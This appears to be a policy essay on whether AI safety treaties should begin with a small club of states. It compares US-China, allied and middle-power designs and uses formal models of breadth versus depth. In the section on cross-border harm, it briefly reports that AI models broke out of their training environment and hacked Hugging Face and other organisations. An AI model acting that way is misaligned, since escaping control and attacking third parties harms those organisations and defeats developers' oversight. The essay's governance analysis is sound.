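# Should International AI Safety Agreements Start with a Small Group of States?

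## What a small start means, and what it must achieve for AI

An international AI safety agreement is a set of rules that states accept together to limit the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. No binding agreement of this kind yet covers both the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. Governments that want one can negotiate a single text with every state from the outset, or a few of them can write rules for themselves and let others join later. The second approach creates a club, a group of states that binds itself to common rules and decides who else may join. The states that write the club's first rules are its founding group. An outsider is a non-member state affected by the issue the club addresses.

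AI diplomacy already includes both small groups and initiatives open to every state. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of an AI organisation that China has proposed, contrasts the two. A group of mostly advanced economies launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2020 around democratic values they already shared. Such clubs accept a smaller membership for the sake of cohesion. China's initiatives invite every state and emphasise openness, respect for sovereignty and development.

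The usual argument for a club is that a few governments can agree sooner than 190, and can amend a text more easily when the technology changes. The usual objection concerns the states left outside, and its weight depends on what the agreement requires of its members.

### What states would have to do

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that researchers had made since 2023. Many would require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acquiring weapons, before developing it further or releasing it. But the UK's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Required testing therefore provides information, and it improves safety only if a government acts on a bad result.

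A duty to report incidents would be a smaller commitment. Each government would warn the others when an AI system had caused serious harm or escaped its developer's control. The United States and China have discussed something similar, a proposed notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

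Limits on training go much further. Most proposals express them in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps computers perform while training a model, because more computation tends to produce a more capable model and inspectors can count the chips that do it. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. A fixed cap also loosens over time, because better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same computation. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap to keep it equally strict.

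Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a state keeps its commitments. Verifying a training cap is intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Few governments would open their data centres to a rival on those terms without strong reasons.

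### Why one state's laxity harms the others

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may fail to protect even the country that adopts it, because people use AI products across borders, and accidents and misuse cross borders too. There have since been examples. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (Dylan Welch, German Marshall Fund, September 2026) reports that in July OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations the same month.

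Published models spread the problem further. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. Developers can monitor or withdraw models on their own servers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that nobody can do this with open weights, which users can copy, modify and redeploy. A strict state therefore has little defence against a dangerous model that a lax state has allowed a company to publish.

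Looser rules outside an agreement can also weaken it through competition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has listed ways this could happen. Firms under looser rules can undercut firms that bear the cost of compliance, and the disadvantaged firms then lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement. Researchers can move abroad. Members can cheat by sending forbidden work to a country without inspectors. MIRI infers these effects from incentives, since there is no actual treaty to observe, but each resembles something companies already do to escape taxes or labour law.

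### The vocabulary

An agreement's depth is how much it changes what its members do, compared with what they would have done without it. The measure goes back to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Several leading AI companies already report testing for some dangerous capabilities, so a treaty that required only those tests would be shallow for the states that host the companies. A cap on training runs below the size of the companies' current ones would be very deep.

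Breadth is how many of the relevant states an agreement binds. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, had 47 adherents in 2024, nine of them from outside the organisation, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The principles are non-binding, which made them easier to sign.

A public good is a benefit that nobody can withhold from outsiders. For example, if careful testing in member states prevents an AI-designed pandemic, outsiders escape it too. A club good is a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders, such as time on the members' computing clusters. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, note that AI safety has features of both. Protection from a catastrophe reaches everyone, but states can withhold the chips, expertise and testing tools that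 produce it, and may well do so because some safety tools also make AI more capable. A club can therefore offer members the tools as a reward for helping to supply the protection.

It needs a reward of this kind because states can free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves. A state free-rides on AI safety when it lets its companies train AI models without limits while other states restrict theirs.

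A small example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a state that practises restraint gives up 10 units, and its restraint brings every state in the world, itself included, a benefit of 3. A state that does this alone has a net loss of 7, and three states together still lose 1 each. Four states each gain 12 and give up 10, so a club of four benefits its members. But a fifth state would get 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining. Any of the four would also do better to leave if the other three carried on, getting 9 instead of 2. The club therefore holds together and grows only if it offers members a club good worth more than 7 or imposes a penalty of more than 7 on states outside it.

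Very large states may be an exception, because a state that values safety highly enough gains from restraint whatever the others do. Economists call such states a privileged group. Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers might supply some AI safety for this reason, but that uncoordinated moves could also intensify the race.

The example assumes that each careful state adds a little safety. In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on the least careful participant, not the average. If one developer's loss of control over a superhuman system could kill everyone, the caution of all the others would not help. The incentives also change. A state that expects everyone else to hold back has no reason to cheat, because its own carelessness would ruin the result for itself too. But this holds only if the state believes in the danger. A government that thinks that the danger is overblown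 and that the first country to build such a system will dominate the rest has a strong reason to race to build one.

AI harms fall on both sides of this line. Fraud, faulty products and much everyday misuse probably grow with the number of careless developers, so a small club does a proportionate amount of good against them. It may do very little to prevent the worst accidents unless it includes, or can restrain, every state able to cause one. Few states can do so today, but the number will probably grow. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million four years later.

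### Three possible founding groups

A club of just the United States and China would cover most frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, whereas if both countries paused, it might take anyone else a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly puts the American lead at around seven months. Reaching an agreement would be the hard part, because each country has the most to fear from the other's cheating. In September 2026, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), President Trump was claiming that stronger regulation could let China overtake America, and China was accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly. If the two countries did agree, adding members might be easier. Scher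 and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow, given the two powers' influence, although no one has tested that expectation.

The United States and its allies would start from the opposite position. They already trust one another with secrets, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a US-led allied partnership for frontier AI as one of four institutions. They also control the chip supply, so they have more to offer members and to deny outsiders than any other group. According to MIRI, American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them, the Dutch firm ASML is the only source of the most advanced machines for etching them, and Korean and American firms dominate memory production.

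But this club leaves out China, the second-ranked AI power. If Finke's figure is right, the allies could accept restraint that delayed the United States by up to about seven months, but a longer delay would give China the lead. Testing, security rules and incident reporting fit within that limit. A long halt does not, unless the allies slow China as well, and then Beijing will see the club as directed against it. Some allied cooperation already is. According to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, a nine-government pact of November 2026 aims to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China.

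The remaining candidates are willing states that lack frontier developers. They can begin without waiting for the United States or China. But a promise not to train frontier models would not be deep, because it changes nothing in a country where nobody was going to train one. Their rules become deep only when they apply to something these states control, for example by barring untested models from their markets or refusing to export a component that chipmakers need. The United States and China would then be outsiders, and the club would exist to change their behavior.

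Blomquist and colleagues offer some support for starting small. Safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food were national or regional before they became international. But the early rule-makers in those fields were regulating their own reactors, airlines and farms.

### Why Europe is the main test case, and where it differs

The European Union began in the 1950s as a club of six states that wrote binding rules for themselves, and it now has 27 members. Smaller clubs have also formed inside it. Twenty-one members use the euro, the Schengen area of passport-free travel includes 25 members and four non-members, and a procedure called enhanced cooperation lets nine or more members go ahead without the rest. Political scientists call this differentiated integration, meaning that some EU rules bind only some members, or also bind non-members. Some of these inner clubs spread and others stalled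 under the same institutions, so the EU allows comparisons that a single treaty cannot.

The differences from AI are large, and most of them made Europe's task easier.

- The founders were military allies or about to become so. Five of the six had joined NATO by 1949 and West Germany followed in 1955, while the two leading AI powers are rivals.
- Europe could offer a large market, a club good that outsiders wanted badly enough to accept a great deal of law in return. The main product of an AI safety club is a public good, so the club would have to find its rewards elsewhere.
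- Europe had decades. The six admitted their first new members in 1973, sixteen years after the treaty that set up their common market. In AI the gap between first and second place is a matter of months, and Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four.
- A country that stayed out of the common market mostly hurt itself. A country that stays out of an AI agreement may endanger the members.
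- European states answer to a common court and check one another's compliance largely in the open. AI inspectors would need access to some of the most closely guarded buildings in the world.

On these points, the European record is most relevant to a club of the United States and its allies, and least relevant to one that the United States and China start together.

For a small start to work, the first rules have to be deeper than those all states would have accepted at once, or the founders have given up breadth and gained nothing. Outsiders then have to join, even though they have an incentive to wait and free-ride. If the club relies on accession conditionality, which makes entry or its benefits depend on meeting stated conditions, new members also have to keep meeting those conditions after they join, when the club has lost its best leverage over them.

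Finally, all members, including those that join late, must be able to change the founders' rules when those rules no longer fit. This requirement is in tension with the other three. Founders' rules tend to persist because later members must accept them and cannot easily change them, an effect known as lock-in. Lock-in protects good rules from dilution, but it would also preserve a training threshold that better algorithms had made meaningless. China, or whichever power joined late, would also have to sign a text that its rivals had written.

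## What has been proposed for AI

The detailed plans for AI safety clubs have come from researchers and think tanks, not governments. The plans differ on who would found the club, what members would give up and gain, how they would treat outsiders, and who could change the rules later. The choice of founders determines much of the rest, because what the club can offer and whom it has to persuade depend on who is already in it.

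### A pact between the two rivals

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written the fullest draft treaty. The United States and China would found it and form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips and inspect data centres. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in any member country would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site.

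Members would also have to stop research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan. But better algorithms keep making a cap on computation less effective, so a cap alone would eventually have to be low enough to cover home computers.

In return, members could keep buying AI chips and running existing models under inspection. They would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, any member could impose sanctions on it and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Withdrawal would take twelve months, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

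The two founders could amend any article by agreeing between themselves, and could ignore amendments that other members suggested. The commentary on the draft refers to "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the council's consent. Scher and colleagues want few vetoes so that the rules can keep up with the technology. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change a threshold for thirty days. Permanently loosening the rules would be harder, since either founder could veto the removal of limits that the other thought unnecessary. Finke argues that states expecting large benefits from AI will care more about judging accurately when it is safe to relax an agreement, so this veto could become a serious grievance.

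The draft has two weak points. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have no initial seat on the council, although the chip controls cannot work without them. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may add states with leverage over AI, and suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants. The consensus rule also applies to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, so either founder could block an inspection of its own territory. The other founder would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which both states would promise not to obstruct.

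*The Coalition* (MIRI, 2025) argues that the two could sign because rivals have often joined forces against a common danger. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union when Germany invaded it, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. In those cases, though, the enemy was an army, and no ally expected to profit from its victory. MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence may look less clear, but expects it to become clearer.

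Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The two powers would start by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs. Other states could adopt the same reporting forms before anyone negotiated a cap.

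Scholefield and colleagues also think that a treaty must include the United States and China, but theirs would pause development only if government AI safety institutes found a model's risk unacceptable. The institutes would examine each model during development if its training computation exceeded a threshold, which they would set and revise. The developer's government would have to impose any pause.

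This gives technical agencies a great deal of power and makes each side depend on the other's agencies. An institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. The United States would have to trust a Chinese agency's finding that a Chinese model was safe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's history of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union and China, which suggests that this would be hard. Sharing complex safety technology took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

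### Allies who control the chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes starting with the states that already cooperate. Each would regulate its own frontier developers, first requiring notice of large training runs and later requiring advance approval. The existing network of AI safety institutes would grow into an international agency that sets common safeguards and checks compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. Belfield thinks the agency would probably leave out China because of general hostility, Chinese anger at American export controls, and fear of espionage.

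Under what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, the club good would be advanced chips, which members would sell in quantity only to states that met the agency's safeguards. The agreement would need the active help of only five chip producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would not help an outsider for long, because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next. A state that lost access could regain it by complying with the safeguards.

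The fourth institution is a joint project to build frontier AI, in which the allies would share costs that Belfield expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and several allies help to fund. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could complain or leave. Belfield ranks this project above private and purely national ones on safety and legitimacy but below both on feasibility.

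The plan depends on Belfield's assumption that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computation. If better algorithms reduce that need, withholding chips becomes a weaker threat.

### Access to markets

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a club that uses trade restrictions instead. An International AI Organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies, for meeting oversight standards. States could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The ban could cover a car designed with such AI, as well as the AI itself.

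According to Scholefield and colleagues, a state would have to restrict trade with uncertified states to earn a certificate. Each new member would therefore make staying out more expensive, most of all if the United States and China both joined. Scholefield and colleagues cite a review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

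*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a similar plan for democracies alone. They would bar uncertified AI services from their markets, and suppliers everywhere would then compete to show that their systems were safe. The paper treats chip controls as a way to gain time, since better algorithms and open weights will weaken them. Market access should remain valuable for longer. But an import ban restricts sellers and does little about someone who runs a downloaded model at home. Customs officers would also need reliable records of which AI systems had helped to make a product, and the paper proposes cryptographic records of origin for this purpose.

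### Coalitions of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China, build advanced AI jointly. It argues that this would help them preserve their sovereignty and give them more weight in setting global rules. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. As precedents, it cites two European projects, the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

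Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, far more than any coalition of middle powers could. It recommends that middle powers concentrate on regulated and critical uses, where buyers care more about security and control than price. Belfield sees somewhat more leverage. Several American allies have cheap energy or skilled researchers as well as their hold on chipmaking, so they could credibly threaten to develop AI without the United States. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence, which makes the threat hard to carry out.

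Joint projects such as CERN and Airbus also differ from safety agreements, because they show that European states can pool money and expertise but have no power to regulate anyone else. The European Coal and Steel Community, which the EU's six founders created in 1951, is a closer precedent for a club that makes rules. Its High Authority could bind companies in all six countries by majority vote. An AI coalition modeled on it would let a common authority set testing requirements or training limits that no single member could veto. Governments would have to hand over far more control than they did for Airbus.

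Europe could also try to spread rules it already has. *AI preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, advises the EU to work with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, and to promote its code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global baseline. OpenAI and Google have signed the code, so they would face little extra work. But the partner governments would be adopting a text written to fit EU law. Support within the EU is uncertain too. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) observed that the EU's AI Act seemed to be losing support even among EU officials.

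*A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, recommends the EU's method of differentiated integration, also called "variable geometry", for middle-power cooperation in general. One of its models is the trans-Pacific trade agreement whose twelve members include Australia, Canada and Chile. CEPS wants the coalition to attract large democracies such as India and Brazil.

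The table compares the four designs that would bind members to common safety rules.

| Proposal | Founders | Members' duties | Members' gains | Outsiders | Who changes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Cap training, stop some research, admit inspectors | Chips and existing AI, under inspection | No chips; force as a last resort | The two founders, by consensus |
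| Scholefield and colleagues | Must include United States and China | Test large models, pause dangerous ones | Shared benefits and trade, in outline | Incentives to join | Safety institutes, for the threshold |
| Belfield | United States and allies | Regulate developers, track chips | Advanced chips, perhaps a joint project | No advanced chips until they comply | The agency for safeguards; Washington for the project |
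| Trager and colleagues | Any willing states | Meet standards, restrict trade with uncertified states | Access to members' markets | Import bans until certified | The certifying organisation |

### The case for including everyone

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. It argued that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China has an obvious interest in this position, since American chip controls are aimed largely at China. But the complaint about exclusion has support elsewhere. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

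The drafts give these countries reason to worry. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need American and Chinese signatures, and Brazil would have no vote on what counted as medium-sized. If Brazil stayed out, it could not buy chips. If another government suspected it of building superintelligence, Brazil could face an attack under a treaty it had never accepted. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and governments have long disputed whether it allows force before one happens.

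Countries without an AI industry may also want an agreement to cover different subjects. Scholefield and colleagues leave job losses and global inequality out of their treaty because the measures they review would not address them. A government that expects AI to destroy its call-centre industry, and has no frontier developer to restrain, might reasonably put those subjects first. It would bear some of the burden of chip controls without having helped decide their purpose.

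*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* warns that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, a criticism that scholars also make of the nuclear regime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Belfield accepts that people may also see the Secure Chips Agreement as unfair and arrogant. The criticism applies less to the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, because its founding members would stop training frontier models too. Their treaty would give only some states the power to make decisions, while Belfield's agreement would also let some states build what others could not.

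Finally, a club can harden into a bloc. Belfield expects chip restrictions to encourage smuggling, training methods that use fewer chips, and rival chip industries. Once an excluded power can supply itself with chips, the club loses its main leverage over that power. Each side may then see its own restraint as helping the other, and smaller states will come under pressure to choose a side. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organisation already offers them an alternative to the club.

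### The reply

Advocates of clubs do not think the alternative is a fair universal treaty. In 2025, Bayer saw no prospect of a binding agreement among the major powers. Belfield argues that consensus or equal voting in a joint project would risk gridlock, and that American export controls already restrict chips around the world. The Secure Chips Agreement would at least give a state a way to regain access. That is a good argument for China, but a less persuasive one for a country that can buy the chips it wants today, because the agreement would be a new restriction.

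They can also point out that unequal arrangements have attracted nearly every state. The IAEA's first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power plants. The agency now has 178 members, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though unequal, has 191 parties. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. Scher and colleagues regard even one such exception as unacceptable for superintelligence, so their proposed treaty provides for the use of force.

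Belfield proposes an AI agency that, like the IAEA, would both prevent misuse and spread peaceful uses. It would help poorer members with training and computing. A French government commission has recommended a similar "1% AI" scheme to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. Advocates of starting with a small group can also argue that safety is partly a public good, so a country with no AI industry would benefit from the founders' restraint without signing anything.

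These replies address entry and benefits better than the demand for a say in the rules. Trager and colleagues' design leaves the most room to meet that demand, because it separates writing standards from enforcing them. Scholefield and colleagues note that the certifying organisation could sit within the UN. All states could then help to write the standards, while a few large markets began enforcing them without waiting for the rest. Standards would take longer to agree, and might be weaker. Poor countries could still lose exports because they lacked the regulators to earn a certificate, unless richer members paid for shared regional institutes to do the testing.

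## Does starting small give deeper agreements? Models and statistical tests

Plans for an AI club assume that a few states will accept stricter rules than a large group would, and that these rules will survive as other states join. Political scientists have examined these assumptions using formal models and data on trade and European integration. The models show how starting small can produce deeper agreements, but most assume that the founding states are the ones that want the strictest rules.

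### Admitting the keenest states first

Many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to have. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, asked why self-interested governments would choose to start small. In their model, states differ in how much cooperation they want. Members set a single policy by a two-thirds vote, such as a limit on how much each may pollute a shared sea, and all of them must follow it.

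If every state joins at the outset, the reluctant ones vote too, and the limit ends up loose. If only the keenest states join at first, they agree on a strict limit, then admit the others in order of keenness as each becomes willing to accept it. Newcomers would like to loosen the limit, but that also takes two-thirds of the votes, and newcomers who arrive a few at a time don't have that many.

The voting rule matters as much as the small start. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates this with eleven states that decide by simple majority. If all eleven join at once, they adopt the level that the sixth keenest prefers. If only the five keenest join, they adopt the level that the third keenest prefers, which is stricter. But if those five later admit the other six, the sixth keenest becomes the middle voter and the early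 gain disappears.

A two-thirds rule preserves much of the gain from starting small. Suppose the same eleven states move the limit in small steps, and each step needs two-thirds of the votes. If all eleven began together, they would tighten the limit only as far as the eighth keenest state wants. If the three keenest began alone and admitted the rest one by one, the limit would start at the second keenest state's level and loosen only to the fourth keenest's.

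Downs and colleagues drew their evidence from the EU and twenty environmental agreements. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) read the results as showing that gradual growth explains the deep cooperation of the EU and some environmental bodies. Twenty agreements can reveal a pattern, but they are weak evidence of cause, because a demanding treaty deters states and so may begin with few members whatever its founders intended. The EU is a single case, and nobody can observe the treaty that all of Western Europe would have signed in 1957. That treaty would probably have been shallower, since, as Gilligan notes, some governments did not want to integrate as far as the six founding members.

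### A worked example

An invented example shows how large the gain from starting small can be. Five states can set a common AI rule at any strictness from 0 (no restraint) upwards. The levels they would most like everyone to follow are 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2. They raise the rule one step at a time, every change needs all members' consent, and a state outside the agreement shows no restraint.

| Members | Common level | Total restraint | Level of the least careful state |
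|---|---|---|---|
| All five at once | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| The three keenest | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| The three keenest, then the fourth | 7 | 28 | 0 |

The three keenest states more than double the total by leaving the others out. The fourth state would prefer level 4, but if it can tolerate a rule three levels stricter, it joins at level 7 and the total reaches 28. It cannot then loosen the rule without the founders' consent.

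Starting small still gives a deeper agreement under Downs and colleagues' two-thirds voting rule, though the numbers change. If all five states started together, tightening the agreement would take four votes. Only three states want to go beyond level 4, so the agreement would stop there, for a total of 20. If those three started alone, they would need only two votes and would reach level 8, for a total of 24. Even if the other two then joined, they could not loosen the agreement, because that would take four votes and only three states would want it. But the fourth state would accept level 7 at most, so the founders would do better to settle for 7 and let it in.

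The last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion. In a weakest-link problem, where safety depends only on the least careful state, five states at level 2 are safer than four at level 7 and one at 0.

The example also assumes that the fourth state will accept level 7. Because that state could free-ride instead, some reward or penalty has to make accepting worthwhile.

### Must every member follow the same rule?

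Gilligan traces the trade-off between breadth and depth to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. A state that wants to keep polluting a shared sea does not want its neighbours to pollute it too. If limits can differ, two keen states can set low limits for themselves and a higher one for a reluctant third, still below what it would have emitted without a treaty. All three gain, and the keen states do not have to loosen their own limits to include the third.

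In Gilligan's model, a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that names the members and gives each its own pollution limit. If any invited state refuses, everyone goes on polluting and bargaining continues in another round. Once all accept, they enforce the treaty by threatening to return to their old pollution levels for a time if anyone cheats. The proposer offers each state just enough to make it sign and comply.

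If the proposer adds a reluctant state that cuts its pollution a little, the other members benefit, so the proposer can ask more of them and they will still sign. Gilligan proves that adding a member never loosens the existing members' limits, apart from the proposer's own. In one numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2. A treaty among only the first four reduces it to about 3.5, because the fifth still emits 2 and the other four cut less.

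The fifth state would be better off outside, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. It signs only because, in the model, its refusal would stop everyone else from acting. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties rarely require every relevant state to ratify. For AI, the assumption fits a pact between the United States and China fairly well, because neither is likely to accept a tight limit on training while the other refuses. It fits a club of allies much less well if they intend to go ahead anyway, because China could then stay out while they act.

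Some duties can vary between members more easily than others. Governments could pay different amounts towards joint safety research, or be required to test different numbers of models. A training cap is harder to vary. If one member is allowed to train more dangerous models than the rest, and a company there publishes the weights, people in the other member states can get those models despite their own stricter caps. Rivals also resent unequal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

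A small agreement can be broad if we count only the relevant states, as Gilligan does. The Montreal Protocol on ozone started in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. By the estimate quoted earlier, the United States and China have about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a pact between them would be broad on this measure.

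Stone and colleagues accept that tailored terms could, in theory, bring in every state, but they doubt that governments negotiate this way, because haggling over each country's quota takes a lot of time and resources. Most treaties use general rules, such as equal percentage cuts. Even the Kyoto Protocol's varied emission targets came from arguments about general rules and the exceptions to them.

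Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* compares a uniform treaty with separate deals between pairs of states. A uniform treaty has to be generous enough to attract the state with the highest compliance costs, so it gives all the others more than they need to join. Separate deals avoid this, but a hundred countries negotiating in pairs would need 4,950 of them. In their model, the founder offers a common treaty to states with low costs, adds side deals for states with higher costs, and leaves out those with the highest. The nuclear regime has the first two parts, a common treaty and American security guarantees for particular allies.

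An AI club could copy this by offering a particular government chips or computing time to match what it gives up. But the burden of limiting frontier training falls mostly on the few countries with frontier developers, so a founder that dropped the members needing the most compensation would drop the ones the agreement most needs.

### When a powerful state prefers few partners

States are equal in most of the models above, but Stone and colleagues give each state a size. The largest state chooses the coalition's members and how much effort they must make. Every member makes the same effort, but a large state's effort produces more of the public good. If a member shirks, all members stop contributing for a fixed number of rounds, then resume.

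The leading state faces two limits. First, a small member gets little from its own contribution, so it will drop out if the leader demands too much. Second, the leader has to be willing to halt cooperation when a member shirks. If the member is so small that its absence barely matters, the leader would rather carry on without it, and because the member knows this, it shirks.

Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of sets of states of varying sizes. As the leading state grew, it demanded more effort from a smaller coalition. In sets with many small states, enlarging the leader from about a third to half of the others' combined size raised the effort demanded from 1.80 to 2.86 and reduced the combined size of its partners from 0.88 to 0.64, out of a possible 2.

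The trade-off does not always appear. In one example, leaving out the smallest state, which is 1 percent of the others' combined size, lets the leader demand 8 percent more effort and raises total output of the public good by about 6 percent. Leaving out the next smallest state as well reduces output. In another example, each added member lets the leader demand more, and the leader prefers to include everyone. If members can easily withhold the benefits from outsiders, the trade-off disappears because every state contributes.

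These results support a narrow club when the excluded states are small. An AI agreement currently loses little by leaving out a country with no frontier developers and few chips, but China is not a small contributor. The model also doesn't include a second great power that might lead a rival coalition. The model fits the United States and its allies best, and it gives no reason to expect that such a club would grow. In the simulations, smaller leaders have more partners.

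### When enlargement deepens a union

The EU grew from six members to 27 while taking on more powers. Downs and colleagues can explain this by the order in which states joined. Çelebi and Papaioannou (2022), in *International Unions and Integration*, explain it instead by assuming that integration becomes more attractive to each country as others integrate further. A common product standard, for example, is worth more to an exporter when it opens 27 markets than when it opens six.

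A new member then has two effects. If it is less enthusiastic than the others, it moves the middle voter towards caution. But it also makes integration more valuable to every member, including the middle one. Where the second effect is stronger, the union deepens as it grows, so its keenest members have reason to support enlargement. This fits the behaviour of Germany, France and the Netherlands better than models that treat European integration as a public good, in which members contribute less when others contribute more. In those models, admitting reluctant states reduces integration, so the keenest members should oppose enlargement.

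Çelebi and Papaioannou also compare a rigid union, where all members integrate to the same level, with a flexible one, which sets a minimum and lets members go further. Flexibility can lower the minimum, because members that want more integration no longer need the common rule to get it. But it can also raise the minimum, because their extra integration makes integration more attractive to the rest. In their model, a majority of countries prefers the flexible union to the rigid one and to no union.

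The closest AI equivalent is a minimum testing standard, with stricter rules among the members that want them. It could work as product standards do. If members accept each other's test results, each new member gives developers another reason to be tested and governments more to gain from adopting the standard.

Under a training cap, the effect of other states' restraint on a government depends on whether that government fears a catastrophe more than it hopes to win a race. We cannot determine this from the models, and it may change with an election.

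Çelebi and Papaioannou summarise work by the economist Bård Harstad, who found that inner clubs are useful when countries differ greatly and their actions have small effects on each other. Countries do differ greatly in frontier AI, but their actions have large effects on each other. A 2008 model by Erik Berglöf and colleagues is more encouraging for starting small. When decisions need unanimity, the threat that keen members will form an inner club can push reluctant ones to contribute more. This works only if the reluctant states would mind being left out.

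EU history gives these models a rough test. In *Wider and deeper?*, Kelemen, Menon and Slapin (2014) use that history, along with data about federal systems and international organisations, to argue that the effect of a new member depends on where its preferences lie among those of the existing members. A state in the middle of the range should change little. A state more reluctant to integrate than the rest can cause gridlock at first, but the gridlock may push governments to change the institutions in ways that can make deeper integration possible later.

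The expansion of majority voting in the 1980s is consistent with this. Spain and Portugal joined in January 1986, and the next month governments began signing the Single European Act, which allowed them to pass most single-market laws without unanimity. Governments might have made the same reform with ten members, because they wanted to complete the single market. Schneider (2014), in *Domestic Politics and the Widening-Deepening Trade-Off in the European Union*, adds that elections change what governments want, so members' preferences can move closer together or further apart without any enlargement.

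An AI club could not rely on the same recovery, because it might need to revise its rules within months of admitting its first reluctant member.

### The evidence from world trade

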